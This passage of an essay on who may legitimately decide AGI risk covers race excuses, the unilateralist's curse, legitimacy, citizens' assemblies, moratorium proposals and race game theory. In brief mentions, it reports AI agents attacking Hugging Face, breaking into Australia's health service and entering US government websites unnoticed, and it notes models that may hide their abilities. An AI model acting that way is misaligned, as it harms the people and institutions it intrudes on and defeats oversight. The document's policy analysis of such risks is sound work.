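Suppose the rival would run a 20% risk on its own, and the careful company would run a 10% risk and has an even chance of winning. Joining the race lowers the overall risk as long as competition does not push the rival's risk above 30%. But if there was only an even chance that the rival would have built AGI at all, the risk without the careful company is only 10%, and joining helps only if competition cuts the rival's risk from 20% to below 10%. Companies in a hurry rarely become more careful, so the excuse depends heavily on being nearly certain that the rival would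 go ahead.

People have been wrong about this before. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American effort to win could provoke it to race. They add that a race could also start a war, a danger that the formula leaves out.

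The excuse that rivals will build AGI anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Two companies may each be willing to stop if the other does, yet both continue, and each can truthfully say that the other is still building. They need an agreement that lets each check that the other has stopped. A developer that is building AGI only because of its rivals should say publicly what would make it stop, and help set up the inspections that would let everyone stop together. One that lobbies against such inspections probably has other reasons for building.

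Some philosophers would reject the excuse even if joining led to a better overall outcome. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that George's convictions should count, and that he need not treat himself merely as a means to the best total result. This explains why George may refuse without showing that he must. With everyone's life at stake, reducing the danger seems a good enough reason to take part.

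The excuse that a rival would build AGI anyway can justify joining in when the claim is true, joining would lower the total risk, and there is no way to stop both developers. If a reckless taxi driver is about to jump a drawbridge, a passenger does not need the other passengers' permission to grab the wheel. But she should then brake, and if she makes the jump herself because she is the better driver, she needs another justification.

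### When the most optimistic developer decides

Suppose every developer cares only about the common good. They could still take too many risks, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

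1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a project would do one unit of harm, and each developer's estimate of its value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With four developers, the chance that someone proceeds is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are not independent. That weakens the effect. But they may also share a bias towards optimism, because people who think AGI is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it. Such a bias would make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those able to act should hold a vote, but they notice that this would exclude anyone who gave up the ability to act because the project seemed harmful.

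"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when several people could each act alone in a way that affects everyone, each should become less willing to do so. They can share their evidence, correct their own estimates, or defer to a group decision. In one version of the paper's model, one of four developers should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than one unit, instead of more than zero. Groups have sometimes managed to defer. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

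A critic's post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act alone. Many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm, though people may remember its successes better than its failures. Even if the record is good, it includes only actions that humanity survived, so it is a poor guide to an action that could kill everyone.

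The same formula applies when any one person can block a project. If each of ten people has a 16% chance of wrongly judging a good project to be harmful, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them vetoes it. If all eight billion people had a veto, the most pessimistic person on Earth would therefore decide whether AGI is built. Leaving the decision to developers creates the opposite problem, because the most optimistic developer then decides for everyone.

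## Which institutions could decide legitimately?

If neither the most optimistic developer nor the most pessimistic person on Earth should decide how much risk from AGI is acceptable, someone else has to. Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make decisions that bind others. Having that right is different from deciding well. For example, a stranger who took over your savings and invested them well would still have had no right to do so.

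Political philosophers usually base this right on authorisation, fair procedure, competence and accountability. A body has authorisation if the people it binds, or their representatives, gave it power. Its procedure is fair if it follows known rules, hears the people concerned and gives reasons. It is competent if it understands the decision well enough to make it. It is accountable if others can find out what it did, challenge it, and remove or punish those responsible. Few institutions are strong in all four. Nobody elects the people who run a central bank, for example, but a legislature chose to give specialists the job and can take it back.

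Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully. People can be wrong about this, since they have cheered tyrants and defied fair courts. But Abiri's main example matters both for what people believe and for whether the power is in fact rightful. Social media gave people cheap new ways to publish and organise, yet they still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could cause a legitimacy crisis, because however well it performed, people could still ask what right someone had to choose its goals.

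### Should everyone affected have a vote?

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin (2007) asked who should belong to a democratic electorate. A vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Most electorates consist of people who share a territory or a history. Goodin thought the best justification for grouping them together was that their actions tend to affect one another. That reasoning leads to the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

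The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply, because who is affected can depend on what is decided. Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river that flows into its neighbour. Farmers across the border lose water only if the country builds the dam, so we would need to know the result before we knew who was entitled to vote. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since an electorate can put almost anything on its agenda, he concluded that in principle nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Many people reject the principle because it would give Peruvians, for example, a vote on Danish school meals, but it is much less odd to give them a vote on a technology that might kill them.

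The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which only people subject to a decision's authority should vote on it. This fits existing electorates better and avoids some awkward cases. In Nozick's example, a woman's choice among four suitors deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on whom she marries.

Under the all-subjected principle, a farmer in Malawi has no claim to a vote on whether an American company trains a model, because neither the company nor Congress claims authority over her. Defenders of the principle can say that she needs protection rather than a vote, and that Hansson's right not to be put at risk would protect her whoever held the election. This answer is good but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide how much risk violates the right, and no court has jurisdiction over all the world's AI developers.

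It is also getting harder to say who is under whose authority. Abiri argues that AI companies already govern in a sense, because the rules they write for their models shape what people around the world can say and find out. If so, the farmer comes under a company's authority when she starts to rely on its chatbot.

Some philosophers would give people power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Those stakes would be very hard to calculate for most decisions, but they are easier to calculate for a risk of extinction, because everyone stands to lose their life. Although a 25-year-old has more years to lose than an 85-year-old, dividing power this way would still be much closer to one person, one vote than to a decision by a few thousand shareholders.

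### Can companies police themselves?

Companies already make most of the decisions about AGI. After Amodei called on them to slow down together, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but he objects that every part of the plan happens to benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

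Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also asks who pays the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If she earned as much as the employees, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company.

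The companies published their terms soon afterwards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff at METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

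These terms are better than Karpf feared in one respect, because an evaluator who can publish without the company's permission is hard to silence. Outsiders also find things that companies miss. According to Görgen, researchers at Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, which OpenAI had not noticed. The terms do less about Karpf's other worries. A ban on evaluators joining the company for a few years afterwards would reduce the temptation he describes, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit. And if METR reports that a model is dangerous, Anthropic still decides what to do about it, whereas a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop.

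The "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September has the same weakness. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) calls the safeguards sensible but points out that the text relies on words such as "believe" and "should". Görgen adds that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be.

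An unenforced promise can still do some good. If a company has publicly promised to hire an outside auditor, its employees and investors can ask whether it has done so. But a board committee that reads the auditor's report is accountable to shareholders, who gain if the model is released on time.

### The companies' case

The companies can argue, first, that they act quickly. Amodei made his promise about evaluators on 12 September, and METR's staff had their access within five weeks. After Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, the state took a year to replace it with one he would sign.

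They also know more than anyone else about their systems. Trump gave this as a reason for leaving them alone, saying the models were so complex that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine them. But an engineer can know how a model works without knowing how much danger a farmer in Malawi should have to accept. The knowledge also does not always reach the people in charge. Duball and Görgen cite a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff raised security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face. Managers told them testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

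The companies' best argument is that there is hardly any law. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House report were obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the White House agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves several questions open. When no public body is acting, it is surely better for companies to restrain themselves than to wait.

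This justifies acting temporarily, as a passer-by may direct traffic around an accident until the police arrive. She has no right to keep doing so for years, and we would think much less of her if she tried to stop anyone from calling the police. Many people with technical knowledge inside the industry seem to agree. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, notes that more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter in July asking the American government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI development.

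Better procedures inside companies would not make their power legitimate. Meta set up an Oversight Board, somewhat like a court, to review its decisions about what people may post. Abiri accepts that such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary. They help justify how Meta moderates speech, but they don't explain why Meta should have so much power over it.

### National governments

An elected government has authorisation that no company can match, and it can enforce its decisions with fines, seizures and prison. It also has established ways to publish its reasons and hear appeals. Abiri recommends making AI rules in institutions that a political community already treats as authoritative, explaining the rules in terms that people there find credible, and giving people an impartial way to challenge them. Legislatures, agencies and courts do all of this, though not always well.

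Nearly all such institutions are national, but the danger is global. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If Congress allowed a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, the other 96% of the people at risk would have had no vote in electing it. China's government can also stop AI developers, but its citizens cannot vote it out, so it has weaker authorisation even at home.

A national government has a stronger claim to restrain its own companies than to license them to endanger the world. When Congress forbids an American company to train a model, it mostly binds people who can vote against it at the next election, but when it permits the training, it also exposes everyone else to a risk. Restraint affects foreigners too, since they might lose a cure or see a more reckless country take the lead. Those are serious reasons for a government to be careful about how it restrains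 its companies, but people abroad do not normally have a right to veto another country's safety laws.

Governments can give foreigners a say without giving them a vote. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the countries affected, consult them, and give their public the same chance to comment as its own. The state still makes the final decision. A similar rule for frontier AI would require a government to publish its assessment of a dangerous training run and answer objections from abroad before allowing the run. This would give other countries much more say than Australia had when an AI agent broke into its health service, though it would still fall well short of the all-affected principle.

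Elections are also a blunt way to authorise anything as specific as a limit on AI. Someone may vote for a senator because of taxes or abortion and disagree with him about superintelligence. The same is true of most policies, which is one reason legislatures hold hearings and publish bills before they vote.

### What can the United Nations do?

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The panel has since published briefs, including one on misaligned AI agents that Görgen uses as a source on the Hugging Face attack. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss how to govern AI.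 It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027.

Neither body can order anyone to do anything. The panel could still matter a great deal, because states are more likely to agree on a rule if they already agree on the facts. A Chinese or Brazilian official has more reason to trust an international panel than a report from a Californian company. The Dialogue includes many of the countries that earlier AI initiatives left out, though joining a discussion gives them much less power than a share in the decisions would.

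The UN's stronger bodies also have problems. In the General Assembly each state has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. States with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. Many of the governments voting were never fairly elected. The Security Council can bind every member state, but five of them have a veto. Two of the five, the United States and China, have the leading AI developers and could block any attempt to restrain them.

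*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that much depends on who succeeds António Guterres as Secretary-General. The Secretary-General can call meetings and give warnings, as Guterres has often done, but cannot compel a government to act. The veto also applies to the choice of a successor, so a candidate who promised to confront the great powers over AI would have trouble getting the job.

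A treaty is better authorised than a vote in the General Assembly, because each state must consent to it and in many countries the legislature must approve it. But a treaty binds only the states that join. If the country with the most reckless developer stays out, everyone else will still be in danger, even if they have all agreed to be careful.

### A global citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose an assembly of ordinary people from around the world. They think rivals keep racing largely because none can be sure that the others would slow down too. Reassuring them requires both inspections and a witness they all believe. An evaluator hired by a laboratory to judge it against risk thresholds the laboratory wrote is unlikely to convince its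 competitors, let alone the Chinese government. Landemore and Tang therefore want the assembly to be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot, so that they resemble the whole population, and gives them time and information to discuss a question. Drawing lots globally is difficult because there is no list of everyone in the world. A 2021 Global Assembly on climate change got around this by choosing 100 places at random, weighted by population, and asking local organisations to recruit candidates near each one. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe work on another global assembly that would begin with climate and could take up AI.

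If a 100-member assembly matched the world's population, about 18 members would be Indian, 17 Chinese and four American. A purely random draw would have roughly a three in four chance of including nobody from Malawi. A small assembly can also reach the wrong result by chance. If 55% of humanity would support a halt after hearing the evidence, 100 randomly chosen people would have about an 18% chance of failing to produce a majority for it. With 1,000 members, that chance falls below one in a thousand, so a decision this important calls for a large assembly that deliberates mostly in small groups.

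In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore proposes a three-stage plan for creating a kind of constitution for AI. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and should never do, and would produce a draft statement within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would meet, ideally alongside referendums, and send their conclusions to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

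The usual objection to assemblies, that ordinary people lack the expertise, is much stronger when the job is checking whether a laboratory has kept its promises than when it is writing a constitution. A taxi driver from Lagos can say as well as any engineer what risk to her children she would accept, but she can't tell from a training log whether a model has been hiding its abilities. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may act, and afterwards to judge whether they acted legitimately. It could also appoint the evaluators and receive their reports, which would answer Karpf's question about who employs them. The members would still depend on experts to explain the danger, and because experts disagree widely about it, whoever chose the speakers could strongly influence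 the result.

**Independence.** Landemore suggests starting with the companies' chatbots because only they can reach a billion people quickly. The firms that the first draft is supposed to govern would then control it. She acknowledges the dangers. The Economist compared 25 AI models with the World Values Survey and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any of the 88 countries surveyed, so a model that summarised everyone's answers might skew them towards its own values. Using several models would leave more of a record to check, but a few companies would still control them all.

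She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without starting again. The comparison is less comforting than she intends, because women in some of those countries waited more than a century for the vote, and she wants to hurry because AGI may not leave people that long. Later stages of the plan would reduce the companies' influence, but governments would also put pressure on an assembly. A member from a dictatorship may have family at home whom the government could punish, and 100 people are easier to bribe or threaten than an electorate.

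The UN would convene the final assembly. The assembly's constitution would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces as a treaty but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. Landemore expects states that refused to take part to lose standing, and perhaps access to joint safety research and chips. This seems unlikely to work against the United States, whose companies design most of the best AI chips. Influence that builds over decades would also come too late if AGI arrives within a few years.

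National citizens' assemblies have had most effect when an elected government took up their advice. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government held a referendum, and in 2018 voters agreed by about two to one. The assembly's members examined the question closely, but the referendum gave the change its authority. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate unfiltered, but the government and parliament then dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly also dissolves when its work is done, while a trade union or political party will still be there a year later to notice if the government has ignored the assembly's recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to such temporary bodies and too little to the lasting publics that shape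 how people act together.

An easier way to begin may be to make citizens' deliberation part of the UN's Global Dialogue. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by several research and advocacy groups, proposes this and has published recommendations for the next meeting in July 2026. The immediate effect would be small, because citizens would be advising a meeting that has no power to decide. But diplomats would have to hear what a balanced group of people thought after considering the evidence, and organisers could learn how to run a global assembly before any decisions depended on it.

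### An experiment with a thousand Americans

Companies have already tested some of these methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants used an online platform called Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", trained a model on it, and compared it with a model trained on the constitution Anthropic wrote itself.

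The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and religion, and did about as well at language and mathematics. This is evidence that public input need not make a model worse.

The exercise is weaker evidence that the public can govern AI. The participants were all American, and they voted on statements without debating them, so it was closer to an elaborate survey than to an assembly. Anthropic also kept control of what happened next. It published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and from the model. Nobody had promised the thousand participants a binding say, but people do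 not authorise a company's decisions by giving advice it is free to ignore.

Meta has run exercises that involved more discussion. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums considered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep people's data. *Participatory Governance for AGI Societal Impact*, despite its title, reports a survey in which AI-ethics researchers voted on the future of their field and its main conference. These exercises show that organisers can collect and compare the views of large numbers of people, but none asked the public whether anyone should build AGI or how much risk would be acceptable.

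### What can a poll authorise?

Pollsters have asked questions closer to that one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with it. But the paper also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as support, and the finding fits with earlier results. In 2023 about 60% supported a six-month pause, and 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

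These figures make it hard for a developer to say that the public has accepted the gamble. Politicians can also infer from them that restricting superintelligence is unlikely to be unpopular. A poll cannot do much more than that. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. Someone who would tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe and someone who would tolerate none can both say that superintelligence should be "demonstrably safe", and the question doesn't specify who would have to demonstrate it. Respondents may also not have considered that a delay could hold up medical treatments, or that another country might continue development. Some would change their minds in either direction if they did.

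A poll also has no rule that connects the answers to a decision. Voters in an election know beforehand that the result will bind them and when they can next reverse it. Nobody who answered the pollsters' questions agreed that 64% was enough to ban a technology, or that 51% in favour in a later poll would be enough to allow it. The risk of a later poll lifting a ban should worry the campaigners behind the 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose conditions for lifting one include "strong public buy-in". If a favourable poll counted as buy-in, a company with a billion users and a large advertising budget would have a good chance of getting one.

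Sixty-four percent of Americans is less than 3% of humanity, and a ban on superintelligence passed by Congress would bind only people within American jurisdiction. The ban would get its authority from the vote in Congress, though the poll would be a good reason to hold that vote.

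## When is it justified to forbid or slow the building of AGI?

A legislature can have the right to restrict AI and still pass a bad law. Slowing AGI would have downsides for companies, researchers and patients, and some proposals would also require governments to inspect each other's computers. Whether that is justified depends partly on the kind of restraint proposed, because people use "slow down", "pause" and "ban" to mean very different things.

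### Pacing, moratorium and ban

Pacing slows gains in AI capability. A moratorium halts a kind of development for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, and a lasting ban halts it with no end date or conditions for lifting the ban.

| | Pacing | Conditional moratorium | Lasting ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Finish safety work before each advance | Stop at a stated limit | Give up that line of work |
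| What inspectors must find out | Whether each model and its training are safe enough | Whether anyone has passed the limit, and later whether the conditions hold | Whether anyone is still doing the work |
| How it ends | Safety work catches up | Someone shows that the conditions hold | Lawmakers repeal it |

When nobody knows whether the next model will be safe, most pacing plans let the developer continue, more slowly, unless an evaluator finds a reason to stop, while a conditional moratorium makes the developer wait until somebody has shown that it is safe to continue. A pacing law that required evaluators to approve every advance would become a moratorium whenever they refused.

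According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the September accord at the White House covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures do not pace development, because a company could comply with all of them and still release models as fast as before.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore accepts a conditional halt in principle, though Anthropic would itself judge whether the condition had been met.

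The best-known call for a moratorium is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which has gathered more than 70,000 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to stay in force at least until:

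1. scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and
2. the public strongly supports going ahead.

The statement's strict wording would require scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which depends on the builder's conduct as well as the method. The public could also refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, so the prohibition is not purely a safety measure. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would declare it.

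In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed in July 2026, AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter had 1,324 signatories by Willison's account. They asked only for the ability to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

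### What would a worldwide moratorium forbid?

Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and its main limits would fall on three things:

- **Training.** Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the amount at which California's law calls a model "frontier". Anyone using between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. People could go on using existing models but could not retrain them extensively.
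- **Chips.** Owners of more than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected.
- **Research.** States would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

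The limits on training and chips work together. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Anyone who wanted to break the rule quickly would have to assemble a larger cluster, which inspectors could look for.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the other limits would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in just over four years, and a developer could then build a model as capable as those prohibited today without asking anyone's permission. Eventually a home computer would be enough, and governments would have to monitor everyone's computers or give up on the limits.

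Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. The draft agreement would therefore count chips instead. Inspectors would trace sales, watch electricity use, visit data centres and rely on whistleblowers and spies. Ideas are harder to trace, so officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

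They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist.

The larger problem may be that the draft is already out of date. In August 2025 it described existing models as not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much. It warned that once models could automate a lot of that research, governments would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Amodei says that AI has been speeding up the building of its successors since the summer of 2026. If so, inspectors would now have to know what people are asking existing models to do, as well as counting chips.

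### The case for restraint

Two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the campaigner Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Warning shots are useful, but there may not be another before a disaster.

Carlsmith (2026) makes a more careful argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was writing for himself, starts from the fact that safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, they will fail. He says that anyone who admits this could happen but rejects any restraint is in effect saying "our plan is to die" if it does.

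This argument best supports what he calls "building the brakes", which means making it possible to slow down if evidence shows that people must. It doesn't settle when to use them. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that humanity will need the brakes can support building them and still oppose a halt today.

One reason to pause early is that stopping takes time. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* argues that we can't halt at the exact moment a halt becomes important, so development would grow more dangerous while governments were still arranging one. The essay also suggests that one pause would make another more likely, because people would have seen that it can be done. Carlsmith worries instead that a clumsy or badly timed attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Neither prediction has much evidence, and the outcome would probably depend on whether the public could see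 what the pause had achieved.

### The case against

The most obvious objection to a halt is that people would lose benefits, including cures. How much they would lose depends partly on how the halt is designed. The draft agreement exempts existing models and specialised medical AI, which would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that only a much more capable general system could provide.

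One of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. The risk is greater if the regime has to approve further steps, which he calls "green-lighting", and not just halt development, which he calls "red-lighting". To approve a new system, an international body would have to evaluate it, and that might be hard to do without sharing algorithms and other secrets among the participating countries. A body that had those secrets and could refuse approval to everyone else would be very powerful.

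Scher and colleagues reply that not halting would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good argument against having no regulation, but a weaker one against pacing development with strong public oversight, which might also prevent a handful of executives from taking control. A government that can stop everyone else's training is also well placed to continue its own in secret.

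Restricting AI research would have a precedent. America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. But few people outside government had reason to work on bombs, whereas hospitals, universities and small firms all have uses for AI methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban on teaching AI methods could silence many of them, even if only a few hundred were capable of building anything dangerous.

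Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's view that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues largely agree about one-sided action. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. These estimates date from 2025 and are rough. They support including rivals in an agreement and don't count against agreements in general.

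A halt on building AGI could become permanent. Politicians have reason to keep a moratorium in place, because they will be blamed if they lift it and something goes wrong, while few voters will blame them for cures that nobody discovered. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could each veto changes to the training limits, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. The suspension of recombinant DNA research did end, after the Asilomar conference in 1975. But those researchers had agreed to wait for that meeting, where they could decide what to do next, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't name a similar occasion for deciding whether to end its halt.

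A halt could also end badly if it left an "overhang" of unused chips and methods that let AI improve very suddenly once the halt ended. The draft agreement is meant to prevent this by stopping progress on chips and methods too, which makes it more restrictive.

### Would states ever agree?

Even governments that want restraint may fear being the only ones to practise it. Game theorists describe this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Country A's payoff and the second is Country B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

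| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race to build AGI. A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. Companies face a similar problem, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among AI developers that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. To escape the dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races.

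If winning a dangerous race is worth less than a shared pause, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should pause if it expects B to pause and race if it expects B to race. A joint pause will hold because neither side gains by breaking it. With these payoffs, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Inspections are therefore much more valuable here than in the prisoner's dilemma, since evidence that the other side has stopped may be enough to persuade a government to pause too.

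### A model of the race

Which game are the United States and China playing? Roussel and colleagues built a model in which the answer depends mainly on how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence. They assume that:

- There are only two states, each acts as a single rational player, and each chooses once between racing and pausing.
- A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both.
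- A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does there is no risk.
- Winning safely is worth 1. Losing control costs C, which both states judge alike.

Take two equally capable rivals, and suppose that the winner takes everything, so that a state that loses safely gets 0. With the model's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas give these payoffs to each state:

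| C | Pause or race, if the rival pauses | Pause or race, if the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 | 0.06 or 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race |
| 4 | 0.50 or 0.20 | −0.31 or −0.18 | Stag hunt: each copies the other |
| 10 | 0.50 or −0.53 | −1.04 or −1.08 | Both pause |

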